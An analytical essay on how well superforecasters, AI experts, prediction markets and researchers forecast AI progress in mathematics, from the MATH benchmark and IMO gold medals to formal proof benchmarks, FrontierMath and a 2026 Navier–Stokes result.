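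The tournament began just before Google published Minerva's record score on MATH, and half of the initial forecasts were in by about July. At that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which meant they gave only a 5% chance to a gain of more than five points over the record within two years. Many of them probably did not know about the record, and they may also have run short of time in the first stage. AI experts gave much higher forecasts from the start, perhaps just because they heard the news sooner.

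By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts. One participant cited the results of the Hypermind contest and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" It's impossible to say how much of the revision came from debating with experts and how much from the news, because both came in the same months. In their first forecasts, many of the superforecasters seem to have been wrong about the current score, which is easier to correct than the mistake the Hypermind entrants made in 2021, when they knew the current score but misjudged how fast it would rise.

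Steinhardt graded the final forecasts in 2023, before anyone knew the 2024 score, by comparing them with Metaculus' forecast for 2024, which had the benefit of almost another year of information. In August 2023 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile, which was 95%. If the two groups had been right about their own uncertainty, both chances should have been near 5%. The experts' median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. His 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5%, and Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a score above it. He concluded that the experts had done better than the superforecasters, but this ranking relied on the Metaculus community being right.

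It also contradicted what he had written a year earlier about AI researchers. He suggested that experts who volunteer a forecast may be better than average, and that the tournament's forecasters had put in more effort. They had to give considered numbers and were offered some money for accuracy, whereas his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations. Some later accounts don't separate the experts' results from those of other forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites his experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt had said that about the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for 2022, but in the same review he judged that the AI experts in the tournament had done pretty well.

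The 2024 questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the score on MATH was significantly higher than participants had anticipated. Superforecasters had given the outcome a probability of 9.3%, and domain experts 21.4%.

How bad those forecasts were depends on what the two percentages mean, and the institute's summary doesn't define them. They could be the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, or of a range of scores that contained it, but they are too high to be the probabilities of the exact score. If the institute divided the scale into five ranges, a forecaster who thought them equally likely would give 20% to the correct one whatever the result, so we couldn't infer from 21.4% whether she had aimed too low.

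The first interpretation fits the other evidence better. It would place the result at about the 79th percentile of the experts' distribution, which had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. The score would then have to be in the high eighties, which is consistent with the known bounds of 69.6% and 94.8%. The institute also described the result as higher than expected, which fits this interpretation. The calculation is rough because the institute might have averaged the participants' probabilities, while Steinhardt's figures were for the group as a whole.

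If this interpretation is right, the experts' miss was ordinary, since about one result in five should land that high. The superforecasters did worse. The result was near their 91st percentile but below their 95th, so the failure that Metaculus had considered quite likely in 2023 did not happen. Both groups missed by far less than the Hypermind crowd had for June 2022, although they were forecasting almost two years ahead and the crowd less than one.

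## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

The participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast the year an AI would win an olympiad gold medal, and they did worse on that question than on MATH. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups had given higher probabilities to the outcomes on the other three AI benchmarks that the institute has scored.

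Like the MATH percentages, these are ambiguous. They could be the probability of a gold medal by July 2025, in which case both groups thought it would very probably take longer. If they are instead the probability that the first gold medal would come in 2025, the forecasts look less bad, because even a forecaster who spread her probability evenly over twenty years would have given each year only 5%. Either way, the experts thought the outcome nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

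### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had forecast the same milestone in November 2021. Christiano was an alignment researcher who had been at the 2008 olympiad, and Yudkowsky was an early and pessimistic writer on the subject. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and were looking for a question about the near future that they would answer differently.

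In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before one of the olympiads of 2022 to 2025 could win gold there within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3.

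Christiano thought the hardest olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, looked very hard for machines. People who can solve them usually win gold, so at first he thought an AI gold medal was very unlikely too. Then he looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and raised his probability a lot. He noted that problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, and that a determined programmer could probably solve most of the geometry without any AI. In some years four solutions are enough for gold. An AI would also have four olympiads in which to try. If it could win only when the problems happened to suit it, and they did so one year in ten, its chance of at least one gold would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

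He thought bronze or silver much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%. He admitted he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky spent less time on his number. He said he would have to think more and look at any available metrics before saying how far above 16% he would go. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky had a broader distribution than he did, in line with Yudkowsky's general view that the future is hard to predict.

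Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. Christiano proposed scoring their forecasts by the probability each had given to the actual outcome. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by two to one (16% against 8%), and no gold would favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (92% against 84%). Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number, which would earn him more credit if the gold medal was won. Yudkowsky did not name one, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

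Some people expected faster progress than either of them. One reader of Christiano's post gave gold a 30% chance, on the intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. Another created a market on the question on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. The early price implied a 58% chance, but a trader who thought that was far too high bet it down to 40%. In 2020, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy had already predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), listeners took his prediction for a joke because it rested on two data points, but it now looks conservative.

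A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, commented on Christiano's post that the gap between his 8% for a gold medal and his 4% for the hardest problem was too small. The commenter gave the example of 2015, when the five easiest problems were all of types that suit computers, so a specialised AI might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6.

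### The crowds in the last year

Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* in March 2021. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The median barely moved after that. It was 15 August 2026 when the number of forecasters had grown from 281 to 296. On 4 July 2025, less than two weeks before that year's olympiad, it was 21 June 2026.

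The question requires an open-source AI, and the systems that reached gold level in July 2025 belonged to OpenAI and Google, which had not released them. Those results therefore don't show that forecasters on this question underestimated progress by about a year. The first clear candidate is a system from Nvidia that reached the gold line in July 2026, the median date forecast in October 2024. A strict judge might still reject it, because the IMO Grand Challenge, the public challenge that Christiano and Yudkowsky started from, requires the AI to be public before the first day of the contest.

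Metaculus also asked *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, counting models whether or not they were open-source. In March 2025 the median forecast, from only 15 people, was 21 November 2025. By 4 July the median was 10 January 2026, according to the page for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), a question about a related prize. It is debatable whether these dates were too late. Soon after the 2025 contest, Huang and Yang reported gold-level results from models that were already public, using a program that made the models check and revise their own proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions such a claim but cautions that nobody had verified it independently.

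The market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's question had no open-source condition, so it is the best record of what a crowd expected just before the event. The crowd became less confident in the correct answer as the contest approached. The market's price was 69% on 25 May 2025 and 58% on 7 June, as shown beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*. By 12 July, three days before the contest, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%.

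These prices are only a rough guide. On 25 May a separate Manifold market gave gold at the 2025 olympiad just a 52% chance, although that was the only olympiad left before the end of 2025. The two markets should have agreed closely, so the 17-point gap must have come from differences in their rules or careless trading.

### Silver, gold and claims of perfection

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) reports that no AI system could earn a single point at the olympiad in 2023. A year later, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. The systems needed two to three days of computation, far more time than contestants get, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international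 math competition*.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that a language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's IMO and failed on problem 6. Both models worked within the time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. The organisers marked only Google's solutions, and Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score in Google's announcement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former olympiad medallists marked OpenAI's. Google's certified result is enough to date the gold-medal score to July 2025, even if one doubts OpenAI's marking.

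Yudkowsky's forecast on the gold medal was better than Christiano's, since the Manifold market resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. The event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen, because no AI solved the hardest problem under contest conditions in any of the four years.

AlphaProof came close in 2024 to the second outcome, which Christiano had given a 4% chance. It solved problem 6, which almost no contestants solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. Without that exception, AlphaProof would have fallen short only because it used days of extra computation.

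In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the organisers for marking and that its rules allowed no human help during the test. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked both companies' entries. The published evidence comes mainly from the companies' own statements, so it is weaker than Dolinar's confirmation of Google's score a year earlier.

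An investor, Deedy Das, claimed perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, after running his own test in which AI agents marked the solutions. Nvidia's official entry in the same contest gives good reason to distrust such marking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold line. Nvidia's own AI checkers and a separate panel of AI judges, which marked the proofs afterwards, both estimated about 32. The whole discrepancy came from problems 3 and 6, where the AI judges gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded each proof one point. AI marking was thus least reliable on the hardest problems, which separate a perfect score from an ordinary gold.

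Even so, expectations had changed greatly since 2021. *hurtling through 2026* reviews a set of predictions for 2026 that put solving that year's hardest olympiad problem at the low end of its range.

### Why a medal is a noisy target

A medal depends on an AI's ability, on which six problems the jury picks, and on how well several hundred teenage contestants do on them. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI tried to work out what each possible result would mean. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result. It also warned that people might learn nothing new from such a medal, because nearly all of that chance came from cases where the problems happened to be solvable by long, tedious calculation. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 that way in 2024, applying the given property over and over in a case-by-case analysis that people would not want to read. Epoch AI thought AlphaProof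 had been a bit unlucky in 2024, because the contest had two difficult combinatorics problems, and only three of the previous ten olympiads had two that hard.

The 2025 problems also had an unusual spread of difficulty. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI examined the result using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

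On that problem set, an AI that could solve every problem rated up to 25 would score 35 points, and so would one that could solve every problem rated up to 45. A score of 35 therefore gives only a rough idea of how good the two language models were. In a more typical year, an AI at the lower end of that range would have solved four problems at most. Epoch AI had earlier found that four full solutions were enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years.

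The cutoff for gold adjusts only for how hard people find the problems. Problem 1 in 2025, about lines drawn through a triangle of points, had the lowest difficulty rating of the six. A contestant needs to see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, which reduces every larger case to a small one. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the OpenAI and Google models took paragraphs of algebra. None of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved problem 1, though Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, which was rated 25. Similarly, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed on one rated 35.

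The gold cutoff also varies a lot from year to year. Nvidia's 30 points would have won gold in 2021, 2024 and 2026 but not in 2022, 2023 or 2025. A score of 35 would have won gold in all six years, but it was exactly the cutoff in 2025, so one lost point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was the models' reliability. Each model made a single submission per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap.

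### Which forecasts were bad

The table lists the main forecasts that gave a probability and have a clear outcome.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2021 | Gold at an olympiad of 2022 to 2025 | 8% | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | Same | at least 16% | Yes |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Hardest problem solved, 2022 to 2025 | 4% | No |
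| Superforecasters | June to October 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Domain experts | June to October 2022 | Same | 8.6% | Yes |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | Gold by the end of 2025 | 45% | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Just before the 2025 contest | A language model solves three problems | 60% | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Just before the 2025 contest | A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Yes |

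Epoch AI's 5% forecast looks like the worst of its predictions, and it shows how misleading such a list can be. Both language models solved problem 3, so the event happened. But Epoch AI had chosen problems 3 and 6 because they are normally the hard ones, and in 2025 problem 3 was only of medium difficulty. It found no creativity in the solutions either. The forecast failed as written, while the belief behind it, that language models could not yet solve hard olympiad problems, survived the contest. (Its forecast about AlphaProof has no outcome, because Google entered a language model instead.)

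Luck with the problems could also have changed the result for everyone who forecast gold by the end of 2025. With a second hard problem in the set, the models might well have won silver, and Christiano's 8% would have looked accurate. But bad luck would not have delayed the medal for long, since a system that Nvidia released for free scored an officially marked 30 points only a year later.

One way to separate bad luck from bad judgement is to compare the early forecasts with what a well-informed person would have said just before the contest. If we take Manifold's 45% as that later forecast, even a well-informed person would have been surprised by a factor of about 2.2 (1/0.45), and we can't blame anyone in 2021 or 2022 for that part of the error. The rest comes from failing to foresee how good AI would be by mid-2025. It is a factor of about 3 for Yudkowsky, between 5 and 6 for Christiano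 and the domain experts, and about 20 for the superforecasters, if their 2.3% was the chance of gold by that date. Using the market's price from late May, 69%, would make these last factors about 1.5 times as large.

On this measure, Yudkowsky at worst gave a low probability to something that happened, while the superforecasters were badly wrong. They also made their forecasts later than Christiano did, and most of them revised their answers after Minerva had shown how quickly language models could improve at mathematics.

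Christiano's forecast is the hardest to judge. He had said beforehand that he thought his picture of the future was clear enough that a gold medal should surprise him, and that one would suggest his error bars were too narrow. By that standard, his 8% forecast was a mistake. But he had described quite well how it would happen, with an AI winning gold on a favourable set of problems while still unable to solve the hardest one.

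## Formal proof benchmarks and how fast they were saturated

Forecasters made numerical predictions about AI winning an olympiad gold medal. AI systems also went from very low to near-perfect scores on formal proof benchmarks, but dated forecasts of those scores seem very scarce.

### What people expected

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada in which the median score is typically zero out of 120. Manifold ran a market on the benchmark called *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*. In December 2025, its prices implied a 13% chance of 2025 or 2026, a 16% chance of 2027 or 2028, and an 11% to 13% chance for each later two-year period up to 2040, with a median of about 2032.

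These prices are hardly a forecast, though they look badly pessimistic. They were close to 12.5% for each of the eight outcomes, which is what someone with no opinion would give, and apparently only two people had traded. The market also requires a single model to pass 95% in three formal languages, Lean, Isabelle and Coq, so success in Lean alone cannot resolve it.

In another Manifold question, traders gave a 67% chance that AI would be working as an entry-level data analyst less than two years after a single model had solved 95% of miniF2F (the older formal benchmark), MATH, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU. We can't tell from this when they expected a model to reach 95%.

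The only other predictions are remarks by researchers, none of which gave a date for the progress they discussed. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues wrote that problems needing more than two non-trivial steps were generally out of reach of the provers they tested. A few months later, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They suggested that continuous self-improvement might need little more than a supply of formal statements of varied difficulty, which researchers could eventually produce automatically.

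*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee et al., 2024) introduced the harder benchmark and said that progress on it would require "significant advancements in automated mathematical reasoning". The conference slides called for "significant breakthroughs" both in planning proofs and inventing lemmas (intermediate results) and in finding and using results from existing libraries of formal mathematics. This may well have been right, since the first system to solve the whole Lean set proved an average of 18 lemmas and theorems per problem. But the remark can't be scored as a forecast, because it didn't say how long the breakthroughs would take.

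### Four years on miniF2F

The 2021 results on miniF2F were low, but not as low as those on MATH. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-f proved 29.2% of the test statements in Lean with eight attempts at each, but it relied heavily on Lean's own automation. A program with no learned component proved 18.0% by trying a fixed list of Lean's proof commands. In Metamath, a formal language without such commands, GPT-f proved only 1.6% with eight attempts.

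OpenAI's next prover learned by expert iteration, in which a model searches for proofs, trains on the ones that Lean accepts, and then searches again. Polu and colleagues tested it on the validation half of miniF2F, the 244 problems that researchers use while developing a system. Before the main rounds of training, it solved 28.5% of them with one attempt per problem and 35.5% with eight, compared with 23.9% and 29.3% for GPT-f.

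By the end of 2023, the best scores came from systems that wrote proofs in Isabelle. *Formal theorem proving*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists 51.2% on the test half for Lyra and 57% on the validation half for LEGO-Prover. It also lists 80.7% on the test half for Kimina-Prover Preview, a Lean prover from April 2025. The page labels this a single-attempt score, which is doubtful because provers of that generation usually needed hundreds of attempts per problem to reach their best results.

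Opinions of miniF2F changed quickly in 2025. In August, *Thinking Machines* (2025), an overview of AI for mathematics, still described consistent performance on the harder problems as "elusive", though it may have been out of date when it appeared. In October, *Ax-Prover* (2025) called the benchmark "now saturated". A year later, *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described it as "effectively solved".

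### Two years on PutnamBench

PutnamBench began with 640 problems in Lean and has since grown to 672. About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. In one, contestants must find every smooth function that sends each rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. Tsoukalas and colleagues kept the answers separate from the formal statements, so a tester can either supply the answer, as miniF2F always does, or require the system to find it.

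In 2024, *PutnamBench* tested several systems in three formal proof languages, and together the systems solved six problems. GPT-4o solved one problem in Lean, from the 1988 Putnam competition. The task is to show that for any whole numbers *a* and *b* of at least 2, the product *ab* can be written as *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 with *x*, *y* and *z* positive. The only real idea is to choose *x* = *a* − 1, *y* = *b* − 1 and *z* = 1, and the rest is routine algebra. The project page ranks this problem among the easiest ever set in the competition.

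The table gives results in Lean. The figures for 2025 and January 2026 come from the public leaderboard, as copied in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The 2025 dates are those of the papers that introduced each system.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 of 672 | 1,024 attempts |
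| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 329 | "medium" setting |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| October 2025 | Ax-Prover | 91 | 1 attempt, about 100 tool calls |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average, at most $1,400 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 | $74 on average |

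In July 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 led the PutnamBench leaderboard with a score of 7%. Six months later, the record was over 99%. In October 2025, *Ax-Prover* described the benchmark as still challenging for most provers, and its own score supports this. By the end of September 2026, four systems had reported solving all 672 problems with the answers supplied, according to Asher and colleagues, and a fifth, Midas Prover, had reported solving them all without the answers.

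### What a trend line would have predicted

There are almost no real forecasts to grade, so we can instead check how a simple extrapolation would have done. Suppose that at the end of 2023 a forecaster knew two scores on the miniF2F test problems, GPT-f's 29.2% from September 2021 and Lyra's 51.2%, and wanted to predict when the best score would reach 95%. That is a reasonable threshold for saturation, and the Manifold questions use it.

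A straight line through the two scores rises by 22 points in 28 months, or 0.79 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 43.8 points would take another 56 months, until August 2028.

In log-odds, the score rose from −0.89 to 0.05, or 0.033 a month. A score of 95% is 2.94 in log-odds, so at that rate the remaining 2.90 would take 87 months, until March 2031.

If *Ax-Prover* was right that miniF2F was saturated by October 2025, the straight line predicted saturation almost three years too late and the log-odds line more than five. Log-odds must then have risen about four times as fast after 2023 as before. Both lines were already too low in April 2025, whatever *Ax-Prover* meant by "saturated". They predicted a score of about 64% for that month, but Kimina-Prover Preview scored 80.7%.

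Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and dating Lyra's score to the end of 2023 makes earlier progress look slower than it was. If the score is dated to mid-2023 instead, the two lines reach 95% in early 2027 and early 2029, which is still too late. A trend for the validation problems can use three scores, from GPT-f, Polu and colleagues' model, and LEGO-Prover. The table compares these projections with the same projections for PutnamBench, based on the Lean records of July 2024 and July 2025.

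| Scores used | Straight line reaches 95% | Log-odds line reaches 95% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test, 2021 and 2023 | August 2028 | March 2031 | Saturated by October 2025 |
| miniF2F validation, 2021 to 2023 | April 2027 | mid-2029 | Saturated by October 2025 |
| PutnamBench, 2024 and 2025 | early 2038 | December 2026 | 99.4% by January 2026 |

Extrapolating scores in log-odds worked worse than extrapolating them in percentage points on miniF2F and far better on PutnamBench, because the scores were at different levels. Near zero, equal steps in log-odds multiply the score by a roughly constant factor, so extrapolating a record that climbs from 0.2% to 7% in a year predicts rapid gains. Above 50%, equal steps add fewer and fewer points. This amounts to assuming that the last problems will be the hardest to solve, but progress on miniF2F didn't slow down in that way.

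The good result on PutnamBench was also partly luck, because the log-odds line started from a single solved problem. If GPT-4o had solved two problems, the line would have reached 95% four months later. If it had solved none, the line could not have been drawn, since the log-odds of zero are undefined.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Many of miniF2F's formal statements were wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and English versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. These errors can lower or raise a score, because a statement that is false as written has no proof, while one that leaves out a difficulty is easier than the intended problem.

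Ospanov and colleagues corrected miniF2F's statements and then tested systems that start from the English problem, as an olympiad contestant does, translate it into Lean and prove the result. The best accuracy was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on the corrected one. Provers had supposedly exhausted these problems by October 2025, but a month later, systems that had to translate the problems themselves were still far from solving them all. A forecaster asked when AI would "solve miniF2F" would need to know whether that meant only proving statements already written in Lean or also translating them from English.

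PutnamBench had errors too. Aleph Prover found counterexamples to 15 items during the run in which it scored 668, according to its developer, Logical Intelligence. The company's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports 28 corrections during the later run that solved every problem, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. If all 28 original statements had been impossible to prove, no system could have scored above 95.8% on the original set, which is just over the threshold for saturation.

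Scores also come from different problems and languages. Tsoukalas (2024) told other Lean users that many recent systems had used the validation half of miniF2F for more than evaluation. A high validation score may partly reflect practice on the same problems, which is a reason to trust the test half more. The version of Lean also changed. GPT-f worked in Lean 3, and Google DeepMind later published a Lean 4 translation of Zheng and colleagues' miniF2F statements. The extrapolation from GPT-f to Lyra compares a Lean system with an Isabelle one, so some of the apparent progress may come from Isabelle's stronger built-in automation.

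The amount of computation varied even more. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* lists three results for Aleph Prover in January 2026. It solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. Only the last of these results passed 95%, since 637 problems is 94.8% of the benchmark. Average spending rose only from $23 to $68 because most problems never came near the limit and the extra money went to the hard ones.

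The number of attempts is no longer a good measure of effort either. In the August 2026 run, the developers launched each problem once per budget level, but the system could check its work in Lean any number of times. It made 2,538 checks per problem on average and 37,061 on one problem. The cheapest proof cost nine cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. GPT-f's eight attempts in 2021 involved much less effort, so a trend line through both scores reflects bigger budgets as well as better provers.

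Memorised solutions are a smaller concern. Solutions in English to old Putnam problems had been public for decades, and models may have learned from them, although Tsoukalas and colleagues found no formal proofs when they released the benchmark. The 2025 competition provided 12 new problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that five formal provers solved 10 to 12 of them, so the high scores on older problems probably reflect real ability, at least for problems of this type.

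### What this adds to the record

Formal proof adds little to the list of failed forecasts. The PutnamBench market had two traders and hasn't resolved. The researchers' remarks about difficulty had no dates, so they can't fairly be compared with the superforecasters' forecast of an olympiad gold medal, which gave a probability for a defined event.

A forecaster who extended the miniF2F trend at the end of 2023 instead of trusting her intuition would probably still have underestimated progress, on either scale. Her error would not be independent of the other errors in this history, because the jump on formal benchmarks came in the same years as the olympiad gold. Some of the provers behind the jump also learned by reinforcement learning, with a proof checker supplying the reward.

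Choosing these two benchmarks also involves hindsight, since both are well known partly because AI systems later solved them. *MerLean-Prover* solved all twelve of the new Putnam problems, but on FormalQualBench, another Lean benchmark, it proved only 10 of 23 theorems.

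## Research-level mathematics, from FrontierMath to open problems

By the end of 2024, forecasters could have read how badly the 2021 crowd forecasts for the MATH benchmark had done. Later forecasts show whether that warning helped, and the clearest test is FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems take a specialist hours or days. In 2026, AI systems went further and proved results that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. The forecast in this history most directly relevant to those proofs was made in 2016, five years before the MATH forecasts.

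### What researchers expected in 2016

The machine learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey expected mathematics to be one of the last things AI would master. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their forecasts for 32 milestones. One was a machine that could routinely, and on its own, come up with and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The 31 researchers asked about this one gave it an even chance of happening by about 2059, the latest date for any of the 32. The survey's even-chance date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was only a year or two later.

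Another milestone, matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, had a median forecast of 2050. *MerLean-Prover* has since solved all twelve problems of the 2025 competition. The survey's wording sets no time limit and leaves open whether a machine may start from a statement already written in Lean. If it may, AI reached the milestone in about ten years instead of the predicted 34, which is the largest error, in years, in this history.

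The researchers may still not have thought this outcome very unlikely. They gave machines that outdo people at every task a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. If their Putnam answers were spread out in the same proportion, they gave that milestone a 10% chance of arriving within about seven years, and so more than a 10% chance within the ten years it took.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could take over every occupation. These should happen at about the same time, but respondents gave even odds of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122. Since wording affected the answers this much, respondents probably had no detailed picture of how AI would get there, in mathematics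 or anywhere else.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest invited the public to forecast the state of AI a year later, recruiting mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Of the 421 participants, 353 answered the question about FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the group as fairly junior. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, about three decades sooner than the researchers Grace surveyed had.

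The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The error was 0.03 in log-odds, compared with 1.94 for the Hypermind crowd's forecast of the 2022 MATH score.

Forecasters who answered late had an easier task, though. The best score was 2.0% when the survey opened. While it was still running, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 24% by the company's own measurement. In log-odds, the record rose by 3.52 from the survey's opening to the end of 2025, and o3 accounted for 2.74 of that. Anyone who answered after the announcement had less than a quarter of the rise left to predict.

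Epoch AI compared the forecasts made before and after o3 and found that the earlier median was around 30% too low and the later one around 10% too high. These could be relative errors, which would put the two medians at about 28% and 45%, or errors in percentage points, which would put them at about 11% and 51%. Either way, the errors nearly cancelled in the survey's overall median. A different share of early answers would have changed that median, and it might have missed the result.

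The early answers make the fairer comparison with 2021, because those respondents also had to predict a jump they hadn't seen. Measured in log-odds, the Hypermind crowd predicted only about a quarter of the first rise on MATH. The early respondents predicted about 85% of the rise on FrontierMath if their median was 28%, and about half of it if their median was 11%. These shares are rough, since a starting score of 2.0% means only a handful of solved problems. Still, forecasters who could learn from the MATH result seem to have done considerably better than the 2021 crowd, though their forecasts were still too low.

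After o3, the Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. In May 2025, the analyst expected the score to clearly pass 50% by December and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate-level problems might have come close to 75%. The analyst later blamed the error on reading too much into o3's sudden gain and on using the levels to judge how hard the problems were for AI. The levels were a poor guide because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a difficult problem from an informal argument.

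Something similar had happened on MATH. The Metaculus crowd's forecast for the year after Minerva's jump was slightly too high, although whether it was too high or too low depended on a technicality about which results counted. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but it's plausible that people who have just seen a record jump expect too much progress the following year.

The near-perfect match between the median forecast and the result also depended on who ran the tests. Respondents saw OpenAI's score of 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's own tests gave o3 at most 18.7%. Epoch AI also measured the final score of 40.7%. If OpenAI's method had raised that score by as much in log-odds as it raised o3's, the result would have been about 49%, and the median forecast would have been eight or nine points too low.

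Respondents could add an 80% interval, and 132 gave a valid one for FrontierMath. The result fell inside 76.5% of these intervals, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. This is weak evidence of how often their intervals would be right on other questions, because all 132 people were forecasting the same number. If the score had been 60%, many of them would have been wrong together.

The survey gives some evidence that people didn't need unusually high expectations of AI to forecast 2025 accurately. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the rest did. Across all five benchmarks in the survey, however, they were slightly less accurate than the others, by a margin that could easily be chance.

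### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to an open problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. According to Hindustan Times (2026), OpenAI said that an unreleased model had taken 88 hours to produce the solution.

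OpenAI's result deals with a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted papers on the day of the announcement showing that such a force can make certain fluid equations break down in finite time. A commentary on eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* credits the general approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The AI agents were therefore working close to an approach that people had already introduced.

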